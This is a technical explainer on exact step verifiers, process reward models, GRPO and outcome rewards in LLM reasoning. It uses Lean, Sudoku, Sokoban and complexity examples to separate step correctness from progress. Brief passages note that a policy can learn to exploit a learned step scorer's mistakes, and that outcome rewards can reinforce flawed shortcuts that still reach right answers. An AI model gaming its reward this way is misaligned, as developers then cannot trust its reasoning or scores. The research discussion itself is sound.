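# Exact step verifiers in reasoning systems, and how correctness and progress signals divide the work

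## What a step verifier is, and the two questions it separates

Large language models usually work through math and logic problems by writing intermediate steps before giving an answer. These steps, in order, form a *reasoning trace*. A trace can contain an error and still end in the right answer, which is one reason researchers have built tools that check the steps as well as the result. An *exact step verifier* is a program that checks a single step and accepts or rejects it by fixed rules, with no learned judgment. Its verdict shows whether the step is correct, but usually not whether the step brings the solution nearer. A system that has to find solutions needs both kinds of information.

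A correct step doesn't always make progress. Suppose a model has to solve 3x + 5 = 20. Subtracting 5 from both sides gives 3x = 15, which is correct and useful. Adding 0 to both sides is also correct, but it is an *idle step*, meaning one that brings the solution no nearer. Adding 7 to both sides gives 3x + 12 = 27, which is correct but leads away from the solution, since the model now has a larger number to remove. Writing 3x = 25 is wrong, a mistake a pupil might make by adding 5 on the right instead of subtracting it.

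A symbolic checker for such equations can be very short. It moves all terms to the left-hand side and accepts a step if the new expression is a nonzero multiple of the old one. The original equation becomes 3x − 15 = 0, as does the equation after subtracting 5, adding 0 or adding 7. The checker accepts all three steps but cannot rank them, because it computes the same expression each time. It rejects the line 3x = 25, which becomes 3x − 25 = 0, because 3x − 25 is not a multiple of the original expression.

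*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition of a verifier as a function that takes the problem and the steps so far and returns yes or no. It returns yes if the last step follows validly from the problem and the earlier steps, assuming those earlier steps are right. To check a whole trace, one runs the function on the first step, then on the first two, and so on. The trace passes if every answer is yes. Otherwise, the first no marks the first incorrect step, and the answers after it do not matter. Balcan and colleagues wrote the definition for learned verifiers, but it applies equally well to exact ones.

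When earlier steps are assumed to be true, a step can be judged correct even if it relies on a false one. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer that puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million and that of California at 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is false, but the conclusion still counts as logically correct because it follows from the lines above it.

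A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong step, and *complete* if it never rejects a right one. The equation checker is both if "right" means that the new equation has the same solution as the old one. Most checkers lack at least one of these properties. Balcan and colleagues point out that a system that accepts a wrong step builds on it, whereas after rejecting a right step it can ask the model to try again. They also note that their definition does not require progress toward an answer. For example, a trace that adds 0 to both sides of an equation a hundred times would pass.

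A *correctness signal* is feedback on whether a step is allowed, given the steps before it. A *progress signal* is feedback on whether a step makes a solution more likely or brings it closer.

### Rewards, values and advantages

Both signals matter most in reinforcement learning, where a model makes attempts and receives numerical rewards, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing the next step. The *state* is the problem together with the steps so far. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer or finished proof, such as 1 for x = 5 and 0 for any other answer. A *process reward* scores individual steps.

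Where no program can check the steps, developers often train a second model, called a *process reward model* (PRM), to score them. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes a programmatic check from a PRM by describing the check as "checked rather than predicted". A PRM needs step labels for training, and the policy can learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes.

Two further quantities turn the loose idea of progress into a number. The *value* V(s) of a state s is the expected final reward when a given policy continues from there. With a reward of 1 or 0, that is simply the policy's chance of success. The *advantage* of a step is the change in value it brings:

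A(s, a) = V(s′) − V(s)

where a is the step and s′ is the state after it. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, use this quantity as their measure of progress and train models to predict it, which they call process advantage verifiers. Suppose that some weak policy solves 3x + 5 = 20 in 80 per cent of its attempts. With invented but plausible values for what follows, the four steps come out like this:

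| Step | New equation | Checker | Value afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 5 | 3x = 15 | accepts | 0.95 | +0.15 |
| Add 0 | 3x + 5 = 20 | accepts | 0.80 | 0 |
| Add 7 | 3x + 12 = 27 | accepts | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Miscalculate | 3x = 25 | rejects | 0.05 | −0.75 |

The value after the miscalculation is above zero because the policy may still correct the error. Unlike the verdicts, which depend only on the algebra, the values and advantages depend on which policy continues the solution. A strong model would finish from 3x + 12 = 27 as reliably as from 3x = 15. Setlur and colleagues observe that a policy able to succeed from anywhere gives almost every step an advantage near zero, whether the step helps or not.

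Training methods also compute advantages for whole responses. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, in which the policy writes a group of G responses to the same problem. Response i receives a reward r_i, and its advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

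*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for the simplest outcome reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. If three of four attempts at the equation end in x = 5, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about +0.58, and the wrong one gets about −1.73. The update then makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong one less probable. GRPO uses the group's mean as its baseline, which saves the memory older methods need to train a separate network that estimates values.

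If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so the comparison teaches nothing. The standard deviation is also zero, so *OR Else* (2026) includes a small positive constant in the formula to avoid dividing by zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how nearly unanimous groups produce large advantages because their standard deviation is small. For example, a single success among eight attempts gets an advantage of about +2.65.

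With an outcome reward, GRPO gives the same advantage to every part of a response. If one of the right attempts began by adding 0, that useless step gets +0.58, the same as the useful subtraction. If the wrong attempt subtracted 5 correctly and then made a mistake dividing by 3, the correct subtraction gets −1.73. Process rewards are meant to assign credit to individual steps more accurately.

### Steps and verdicts in Lean

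The equation checker is a toy. The best-known exact checker in serious use is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that checks mathematical proofs by computer. A proof in Lean starts from a *goal*, which is a statement to prove together with the assumptions available for proving it. A *tactic* is one command that transforms the goals. The theorem below says that if p holds and q holds, then "p and q" holds, and three tactics prove it:

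```
theorem both (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hp
  exact hq
```

The part before `by` states the theorem and gives the two assumptions the names hp and hq. The tactic `apply And.intro` splits the goal "p and q" into two goals, p and q. Then `exact hp` closes the goal p with the assumption hp, and `exact hq` closes the other. No goals remain, so the proof is complete. (The number of open goals goes from one to two before it falls to zero, so counting goals would be a poor measure of progress even here.)

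Each tactic either succeeds, leaving zero or more new goals, or fails. Together the tactics build a complete formal proof, and Lean's kernel, its core program, does the final check. According to Lean's official reference manual, a faulty tactic can therefore cause at worst a confusing error message, not an incorrect proof.

Like the equation checker, Lean can accept a step that makes no progress. Its official tutorial describes the tactics `revert`, which moves an assumption into the goal, and `intro`, which moves it back out. Using `revert` and then `intro` succeeds but leaves the proof where it was, except perhaps for a changed name. The tutorial also includes a step that makes the goal unprovable. The tactic `generalize` can replace the 3 in the goal 2 + 3 = 5 with an arbitrary number x. Lean accepts this because a proof that 2 + x = 5 for every x would also prove the original goal, but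 2 + x = 5 is false for most x. A partial solution is *completable* if some continuation turns it into a full correct one, and this one no longer is. Adding 7 to both sides of the equation only makes the solution longer, but this use of `generalize` has to be undone before the proof can be finished.

Lean can also reject good mathematics. In *LeanPRM* (2026), which pairs steps in ordinary language with lines of Lean, one solution correctly uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ. But the Lean line for that step names the theorem in a form that the installed version of Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, does not accept, so the line fails and the system labels the step "theorem misapplication". This is a failure of completeness caused by the translation into Lean.

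### How "process reward" came to mean two things

People supplied the first step labels for training language models, because no program could check reasoning in ordinary English. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first comprehensive comparison between supervising the reasoning steps and supervising only the final answer, using grade-school word problems. A model trained on final answers alone got 23.5 per cent of the answers wrong, nearly the same as the 22.3 per cent for a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. Their reasoning differed more. When the final answer was right, annotators found a mistake in the reasoning 19.8 per cent of the time for the first model and 11.4 per cent for the second, though the annotators disagreed often enough to leave wide margins of error around both figures.

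For their PRM, Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first "major mistake" in a solution. A step counted as a major mistake if its information was incorrect, or if one could no longer reach the correct solution without undoing it. So already in 2022, one label covered two different faults. The `generalize` step above has only the second, since it is allowed but blocks the solution.

The same experiments included a reward model trained to estimate value by predicting, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. But its predictions agreed more often with the human labels for correct steps (85 per cent) than with the answer labels it was trained on (77 per cent). Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer, and they warn that the result may be specific to this kind of mathematics. In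 short arithmetic problems, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer and a right step usually helps, so there was little need to separate the two questions.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) separated the two questions, at least in its labelling instructions. The OpenAI team collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems and released them as PRM800K, which later work has used heavily. A *neutral* step was reasonable, correct and easy to verify, and a *positive* step was all of this and also progressed towards the solution. Every other step was *negative*. In the first phase, each solution continued from a step picked at random from those the annotators had labelled positive, or from the neutral ones if none were positive. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were sensible but made almost no progress.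 In the second phase, the team generated whole solutions in advance and stopped labelling each one at its first negative step.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" counted neutral steps as positive when using the PRM. In a test where the PRM chose the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, it picked a correct one for 78.2 per cent of problems with neutral counted as positive and 77.4 per cent with neutral counted as negative. The difference is four problems, and counting neutral as negative did slightly better under another way of combining the step scores. I would not read this as evidence that progress is unimportant, because every candidate was already a finished solution, where an idle step does little harm. Idle steps were a serious nuisance in the first phase of annotation, when annotators built solutions one step at a time. The neutral label also mixed idle steps with misleading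 or ambiguous ones. Jacovi and colleagues later separated the judgments more cleanly by asking about relevance and correctness in different questions, with the rule that an irrelevant step does not invalidate a chain of reasoning.

Human labels are expensive, and *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with automatic labels that measure something different. It defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To label a step, a model writes eight continuations from it, and the resulting answers are compared with the known one. The "hard" label is 1 if any continuation reaches the right answer, and the "soft" label is the fraction that do. The soft label estimates the step's value under the policy of whichever model writes the continuations. In the equation example, the mistaken step 3x = 25 can get a hard label of 1 if one of the eight continuations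 happens to repair the mistake. A correct step can also get a 0 if the problem is too difficult for the model that has to finish it.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured how this change of meaning affects performance. They trained separate PRMs on labels from sampled continuations, from a language model judging each step, and from the human annotators of PRM800K. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, the PRM trained on human labels scored 56.5, compared with 46.5 for the model's judgments and 40.1 for sampled continuations, although the human set was less than a third the size of the others. The order reversed when the task was to choose the best of eight finished answers, with 65.9 per cent for sampled continuations, 65.3 for the model's judgments and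 64.9 for human labels. These differences are small, and a plain majority vote did better than all three at 66.2. The larger gap on ProcessBench may not come only from the difference in meaning, because sampled labels are also noisy, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a PRM, which evaluates whether the current step is correct, from a *value model*, which estimates the chance of reaching a right answer later.

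Researchers still use the term "PRM" in different senses. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) explains in a footnote that some researchers define PRMs as something like value functions, while the paper uses the term to refer to the correctness of steps. An exact step verifier can supply labels only for correctness. The rules of algebra determine whether 3x + 12 = 27 follows from 3x + 5 = 20, but not how likely a particular model is to finish the problem from there.

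## Deciding whether a task needs its steps checked

Many developers build reasoning systems without a step verifier. They reward only correct final answers, and this has worked well enough that the extra work of checking steps needs a justification.

### The case for checking only the answer

To check an answer, a program compares the number in the model's answer box with the known answer, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Nobody has to define what counts as a step, and the result leaves little room for dispute.

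The best-known success without step checking is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO, using 16 attempts per question. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format, so the content of the reasoning did not count. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The team left the reasoning free because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the later R1 model, the team added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

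The team also tried process reward models and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the team's reasons: general reasoning does not divide neatly into steps, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and a policy learns to exploit a learned scorer, which then needs retraining. An exact step verifier avoids much of the judging and retraining difficulty, but it makes steps harder to define because a program can only check steps in a form it can read.

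*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from final rewards need not take vastly more data than learning from step rewards, even though a single number has to be shared out over many steps. The method fits a model of step rewards whose sums match the observed totals, then passes the scored steps to any algorithm that requires step rewards. For traces of H steps, the added error grows at most as H^(3/2) and shrinks with the square root of the number of traces, provided the data cover the steps that the new policy will take. Outcome rewards may therefore still need many times more data on long traces, but not exponentially more. The guarantee concerns only the total reward, so if that reward is 1 for a right answer, a policy can meet the guarantee while reaching right answers by wrong steps.

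### Right answers from wrong steps

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often models reach right answers through unsound reasoning. They generated solutions to 146 competition problems with definite answers, using DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained on outcome rewards, and had mathematics graduate students grade the reasoning. The answers were right for 117 problems (80.1 per cent), but only 58 of those answers had sound reasoning (39.7 per cent of all problems). On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 13 of 31 answers were right, and none of the 13 had a sound derivation.

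Under this standard, one unjustified step made a whole solution unsound. Guessing was the main fault in 34.1 per cent of the flawed solutions, for example when a model found a pattern in a few cases and never proved it. This is often a sensible way to find a numerical answer, even though it makes a bad proof. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to outcome rewards, but they did not test a comparison model trained in another way, so some of these faults may come from earlier training.

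The gap between final-answer accuracy and proof accuracy also depends heavily on the model. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) asked several models for full solutions to 112 competition problems and had experienced olympiad competitors judge the proofs behind the right answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only about 8 per cent of its accuracy when a valid proof was also required, while o3 lost almost 30 per cent. The two had similar final-answer scores, so comparing those scores would not have revealed the difference.

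Right answers seem more likely to come with invalid reasoning when problems are harder. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) cites a ProcessBench finding that 51.8 per cent of right answers to olympiad-level problems had invalid traces. Newer models still get answers right more often than they produce complete solutions at research level. On *IMProofBench* (2025), GPT-5.4 produced complete solutions in 49 per cent of cases and scored 75 per cent on the questions that also have a final answer. On those questions, answer scores had a correlation of 0.51 with human grades for the proof, so the answer is some, but not strong, evidence of the proof's quality.

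### Whether outcome rewards improve the steps anyway

A high share of flawed reasoning doesn't mean that outcome rewards encourage it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that they do the opposite. Let p be the share of traces that are sound, α the chance that a sound trace ends in the right answer, and β the same chance for a flawed one. With large groups and rewards whose standard deviation is σ, the average GRPO advantages are:

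sound traces: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

flawed traces: −p(α − β) / σ

If α is greater than β, training makes sound reasoning more likely on average. With p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.4, the average reward is 0.55, and the advantages are about +0.70 for sound traces and −0.30 for flawed ones. Yet slightly more than half of the right answers come from flawed traces (0.28 of all attempts, against 0.27 from sound ones). So a reward can improve reasoning even when the share of flawed reasoning is like the one Guo and colleagues found.

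The theorem assumes that α exceeds β, which seems a mild assumption because a complete and sound derivation should nearly always end in the right answer. It also treats all flawed traces as a single group, although some can reach the right answer more often than others. In the same example, a shortcut that gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time beats the average of 0.55 and gets an advantage of about +0.50, so training reinforces it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can strengthen a bias that happens to give right answers.

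One set of experiments compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on outcome rewards. When only the answer counted, the original model caught up if both had enough attempts at each problem. When the reasoning also had to be right, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for every number of attempts up to 1,024. An 8-billion-parameter language model checked each reasoning trace repeatedly, and some were also checked by hand, so the results include the errors of the model used as judge. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on a third that contains many physics problems.

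Wen and colleagues also ran the training themselves. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still came from flawed reasoning. One likely reason is that GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group is correct, so the remaining flaws go uncorrected.

Rejecting flawed solutions from the start could also slow early learning. *FAPO* (2025) found that solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning sped up learning early on, when the model could not yet produce fully correct solutions, but may hold the model back later by reinforcing unreliable habits.

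### Whether the answer depends on the trace

So far we have assumed that a model uses its trace to find the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and problems with automatic answer checks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on outcome rewards and took two measurements before and after training.

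*Causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) comes from cutting the trace short at each token, forcing an answer, and comparing the probability of the model's original answer with its probability after the full trace. If p_k is that probability after k of T tokens, then

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where the sum runs over every cut and JS is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. A CIR near zero means that the model had in effect settled on its answer before it wrote the trace. *Sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) asks whether a second model, given the trace with the answer removed, reaches the same answer with and without seeing the question.

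CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17, and CIR ended below 0.1 on 18. So outcome rewards did not reliably improve or damage the traces. Where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer directly did as well or slightly better. On the other tasks, training with reasoning improved final accuracy by 0.18. Imitating a few dozen expert traces before the reinforcement learning raised both measures, as did adding either measure to the reward.

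Neither number measures correctness, because a model can depend heavily on a false step and a trace can point clearly to an answer while omitting half the argument. Testing validity requires an exact checker, and Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) built one for mazes in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained small models from scratch to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid after writing out the steps of A\*, a classic search algorithm. A\* keeps one list of cells to explore and another of finished cells. The checker replays each step of the trace on these lists and rejects, for example, a step that enters a wall or finishes a cell that was never on the list to explore.

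Models trained on correct traces often found a valid path after an invalid trace. The researchers then gave other models traces that belonged to different mazes. These "swapped" traces had the right format but nothing to do with the problem. The table has the results for one family of mazes, before and after GRPO training that rewarded only the path:

| Traces in the first training | Stage | Valid paths | Valid traces among valid paths |
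|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Before GRPO | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct | After GRPO | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Swapped | Before GRPO | 89.1% | 0% |
| Swapped | After GRPO | 98.5% | 0% |

GRPO made the first model much better at finding paths, but fewer of its traces were valid. The model with irrelevant traces became even better at finding paths. With mazes from a different generator, GRPO improved the paths and left trace validity at about 98 per cent, so the decline isn't inevitable. The validator also rejects a trace of thousands of tokens for a single bad operation, and many of the failures were formatting errors.

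Results differed when Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a larger model that had already learned from ordinary text. Training on correct traces gave higher scores than training on swapped ones for all five kinds of maze. On one kind, the scores were 99.3 per cent with correct traces, 76.6 with swapped traces and 78.2 with no traces. The researchers consider this largely consistent with their other results. To me it looks more like evidence that a pretrained model can use the content of a trace, though this is one model on one task.

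A model can also write a correct trace and then give a wrong answer. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), a small Llama model trained on correct traces did this in up to 51.8 per cent of samples on one question-answering dataset and 5.5 per cent on another. A checker that passes every step therefore can't guarantee a correct answer unless it also checks that the answer follows from the last step.

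### When the trace is a means and when it is the product

If people only want the answer, an invalid trace does no harm in itself. For example, a maze path is good if it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, and anyone can test that without reading the trace. In such cases, checking steps is worthwhile only if it produces more right answers.

There is some evidence that labels for each step can train a better reward model than labels for the whole solution. Lightman and colleagues trained reward models on the same solutions with different labels, then used each model to pick the best of 500 solutions. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data tested. Whole-solution labels from a large process reward model also did better than labels from checking only the final answer, which count a solution as good even if it reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.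 But these reward models only chose among finished solutions, so the results may not carry over to training a policy.

Many answers are also harder to check in use than in training. A developer has the answer key for the training problems, but a user with a new problem usually doesn't, and may have only the steps to judge by. Incorrect solutions rarely come with a warning. Among more than 1,700 of them, Dekoninck and colleagues found only 114 that stated that the model could not solve the problem.

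A proof task asks for the steps themselves. The statement to be proved is known in advance, so there is no final answer to compare, and a single invalid step makes the proof fail. The choice between checking outcomes and checking steps partly disappears, because Lean checks every step of a finished proof before accepting it, although a reward for acceptance is still an outcome reward. Separate verdicts on each step also show where an attempt went wrong, and they arrive before the attempt is over.

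### Criteria for the decision

Checking steps is more useful when a model rarely solves the task. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, about 85 per cent of groups of 16 attempts contain no right answer, and these groups provide no learning signal for GRPO. With a 20 per cent chance of success, only about 3 per cent of groups contain no right answer. A step verifier can still check the steps in failed attempts, but it will also accept any number of correct steps that make no progress.

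Long traces also favour checking steps, because a wrong answer gives less information about where the error is. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates that learning to verify a trace of n steps takes about n/ln n times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels, which is 6.7 times for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100. Jia and colleagues' theorem allows for a gap of that size. Correct answers also become weaker evidence of correct steps as traces get longer. In the maze experiments, 87.9 per cent of valid paths had valid traces at the lengths used in training, but only 51.8 per cent did on the longest problems.

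I think whether a task needs its steps checked depends mostly on whether anyone will rely on them. A student, a mathematician or an engineer who reuses an intermediate result needs it to be right even if the final answer is correct. A step verifier is not enough for someone who reads the trace to learn how the model reached its decision, because a trace can be valid and have no influence on the answer.

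Developers also have to weigh the effort of checking steps, which is small for maze operations and large for ordinary English, where somebody must first translate the steps or train a substitute verifier. Before taking this on, a developer can grade the proofs behind a few dozen right answers by hand. If they hold up as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro's did, a step verifier will find few errors behind right answers, and the main reasons to build one would be that the model rarely succeeds or that its traces are long.

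## Choosing what the checker certifies

A developer who decides to check steps must then choose what the checker's acceptance means. The weakest useful verdict is that the step is readable, and the strongest is that no other step would be better. The table gives five possible meanings for Lean and for two puzzles, and each meaning includes the ones above it. In Sudoku, the solver fills a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9. In Sokoban, the player moves around a walled grid and must get every box onto a goal cell by pushing one box at a time, never pulling. Each push counts as one step here.

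| Meaning of "accepted" | Lean | Sudoku | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well formed | The line parses as a tactic | The step puts a digit from 1 to 9 in an empty cell | The step names a box and a direction |
| Legal | The tactic runs without an error | The digit appears nowhere else in its row, column or box | The player can get behind the box, and the cell ahead is free |
| Completable | The remaining goals have a proof | The grid still has a solution | Some series of pushes still solves the puzzle |
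| Completable and nearer the end | Less of some workable proof remains | One more cell is right | Fewer pushes of some workable plan remain |
| Best move | The tactic begins a shortest proof | Any correct digit qualifies, since each fills one cell | The push begins a shortest solution |

Whether a checker is sound or complete depends on which row of this table the developer chooses. Lean's check of a tactic is sound for legality but unsound for completability, as the `generalize` example showed.

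### When a legal step ruins the solution

In Sokoban, a legal move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The player may push a box into a free corner, but can never get behind it to push it out. Unless the corner is a goal cell, the puzzle no longer has a solution. *PACE* (2026) contrasts this with sliding-tile puzzles, where the player can undo every mistake.

Other dead ends come from pushing blocks in the wrong order. *PSPACE-Completeness of Sliding-Block Puzzles and Other Problems* describes an arrangement in which the player must push A, then B, then C. Pushing C first is legal, but the player can then never reach the cell from which to push it back, so no solution contains that push. Small details can decide whether a board is solvable. In *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion*, Baghal (2026) trained a model to generate 10 × 10 puzzles, of which 77.4 per cent were solvable. Removing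 a single wall made 94.5 per cent of the others solvable.

In Lean, a proof step can be legal even if the proof can't be completed from the goals it leaves. *Aesop* (Limperg and From, 2023) describes a Lean tactic that searches for proofs by applying rules, each of which replaces a goal with new ones. For every rule, the old goal should be provable if the new goals are, so that a finished proof is correct. A *safe* rule also satisfies the converse, so it never turns a provable goal into an unprovable one. Splitting "P and Q" into the two goals P and Q is safe, but reducing "P or Q" to P is unsafe because perhaps only Q is true.

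Aesop discards the old goal after applying a safe rule, but keeps it after an unsafe rule in case the search has to return to it. Users declare which rules are safe, and they can be wrong even about a rule that is logically harmless. Suppose the only rule that can prove "P and Q" works on the whole statement. Splitting the statement first is logically harmless, but it leaves two halves that no available rule can prove. Whether a partial proof can be completed therefore depends on what the solver can do next, as well as on the mathematics.

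Closing a goal can also make a proof impossible to complete, because goals may depend on each other. *Nazrin* (2026) gives the example of proving that some natural number x satisfies x − 2 = 0. One tactic splits this into two goals, one to supply x and one to prove the equation. Supplying 5 closes the first goal but makes the second false. Lean accepts the step and the number of open goals falls, but the remaining goal can't be proved.

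### Steps that are bound to finish

A solver that takes only completable steps never reaches a dead end, but it may never finish either. In a sliding-tile puzzle it could move one tile back and forth forever. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, define a kind of step that rules this out. Their system has three parts:

- a set of states, some of which are *valid*, including the starting state s₀;
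- *terminal* states, which are all valid and whose outputs all pass the final check;
- a *rank* d(s) for each valid state, which is a whole number, equal to 0 for terminal states and at least 1 for all others.

An action that turns a valid state s into s′ is *progressing-sound* if

s′ is valid and d(s′) < d(s).

The definition leaves open what "valid" means. In Sunkaraneni and colleagues' software-repair example, it means completable, so an edit must leave some way to reach a program that passes the hidden tests.

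A run of progressing-sound actions can last at most d(s₀) steps, because ranks are whole numbers that can't fall below 0 and each action lowers the rank by at least 1. If the solver always has another such action available until it finishes, it must reach rank 0 within that many steps. Only terminal states have rank 0, so it ends with a correct output. The definition doesn't guarantee that a suitable action exists at every point, so Sunkaraneni and colleagues assume that in every valid state a run can reach before the end, some proposer has at least a fixed chance of suggesting a progressing-sound action. Their error bounds for search also need this assumption.

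For 3x + 5 = 20, the rank could be the number of operations the textbook method still needs. It is 2 at the start, 1 at 3x = 15 and 0 at x = 5. Adding 0 to both sides leaves the rank at 2. So does adding 7 to both sides, since 3x + 12 = 27 also takes one subtraction and one division. A checker that requires the rank to fall at each step would reject both steps, although the symbolic checker accepts them.

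The rank determines how strict the check is. If the rank is the length of the shortest remaining solution, only best moves are progressing-sound, because a single step can shorten that length by at most one. If a Sokoban player follows a plan of 40 pushes when 30 would do, a checker using this rank would reject the wasteful pushes. If the rank were instead the number of pushes left in the plan, the checker would accept all 40, and the player would still finish. A developer who only needs any solution, not the shortest, can use the looser rank.

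Even a perfect run may be too long to be useful. As Baghal explains, the length of the shortest solution to a Sokoban puzzle can grow exponentially with the size of the board, and the starting rank would be enormous in such cases.

Balcan and colleagues need a similar condition to show that a verifier can turn a weak generator of steps into a strong one. They assume that after every correct beginning the generator produces, it has at least some fixed probability of writing a correct next step, up to the full length of the trace. Every such beginning must therefore be completable. For this reason, they consider the result most relevant where the expert who labels the steps judges progress as well as logic, as a teacher does when grading homework.

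### Why an easy check of answers need not give an easy check of steps

Finished work is easy to check in all three tasks. A program can inspect a full Sudoku grid, replay a list of pushes or run Lean on a complete proof. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption about computation, that such a program cannot in general be turned into an equally efficient test of whether a step is progressing-sound.

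The proof uses Boolean circuits, whose inputs and output are each 0 or 1. The task is to find inputs that make the output 1, and a program can check a finished answer by running the circuit. Each step sets one more input, and a partial setting is valid if some choice of the remaining inputs makes the output 1. The rank is the number of inputs still to set. Every step lowers the rank, so the only difficulty is telling whether the partial setting is still valid.

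Now take any circuit ψ with inputs u = (u₁, …, u_m), and build a larger one with an extra input x₀:

C(x₀, u) = x₀ OR ψ(u)

The starting state is valid, because setting x₀ = 1 makes C output 1 whatever the other inputs are. If the solver sets x₀ = 0, C outputs 1 only if ψ does, so the step is progressing-sound exactly when some input makes ψ output 1.

A program that could judge this one step for every ψ would solve circuit satisfiability, which is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a program can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Judging a step is also in NP, since a successful choice of the remaining inputs proves that the step was good. So deciding whether a step is progressing-sound is NP-complete, even though checking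 a finished answer takes only one run of the circuit.

A checker that catches only some of the bad steps might seem easier to build. Consider a randomised critic that never rejects a progressing-sound step and rejects every other step with probability at least β. Run it T = ⌈ln 3 / β⌉ times, and reject the step if any run does. A good step always survives. A bad step survives with probability at most

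(1 − β)^T ≤ e^(−βT) ≤ 1/3

With β = 0.01, this takes 110 runs. The whole procedure stays fast if 1/β grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

Recognising bad steps is complete for coNP, the class of problems whose *no* answers have quickly checkable proofs. If the critic were efficient, repeating it would give a fast randomised method for this problem that never gives a false yes and finds each true yes with probability at least 2/3. Problems with such methods form the class RP, so all of coNP would lie inside RP. Since RP lies inside NP, NP and coNP would then be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

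Reversing the critic's error doesn't help. Suppose a critic never accepts a bad step and accepts each good one with probability at least β. The same repetition would put NP inside RP. (A critic that rejects everything never accepts a bad step, but it is useless because it accepts no good ones.)

The theorem concerns a single program that must handle every circuit, so it doesn't rule out a checker that is fast for one family of problems or usually fast. For some tasks, the general problem is harder still. A finished Sudoku grid is a short proof that the starting grid could be completed. Sokoban has no short proof of this kind. Baghal cites a proof that deciding whether a Sokoban puzzle is solvable is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. In Lean, no program can decide for every goal whether a proof exists.

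### What a completability checker would buy

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* how much a generator could gain from a perfect completability checker, which they call a *process verifier*. Given a prefix of a string, it returns 1 if some continuation satisfies the constraint and 0 otherwise.

In the simplest example, a generator writes D random bits, and the only acceptable string is all zeros. A system that checks only finished strings needs 2^D attempts on average, each taking D calls to the generator. With the process verifier, the system can check each bit as it appears and redraw any 1, which takes two calls per bit on average. For D = 20, the average total falls from about 21 million calls to 40.

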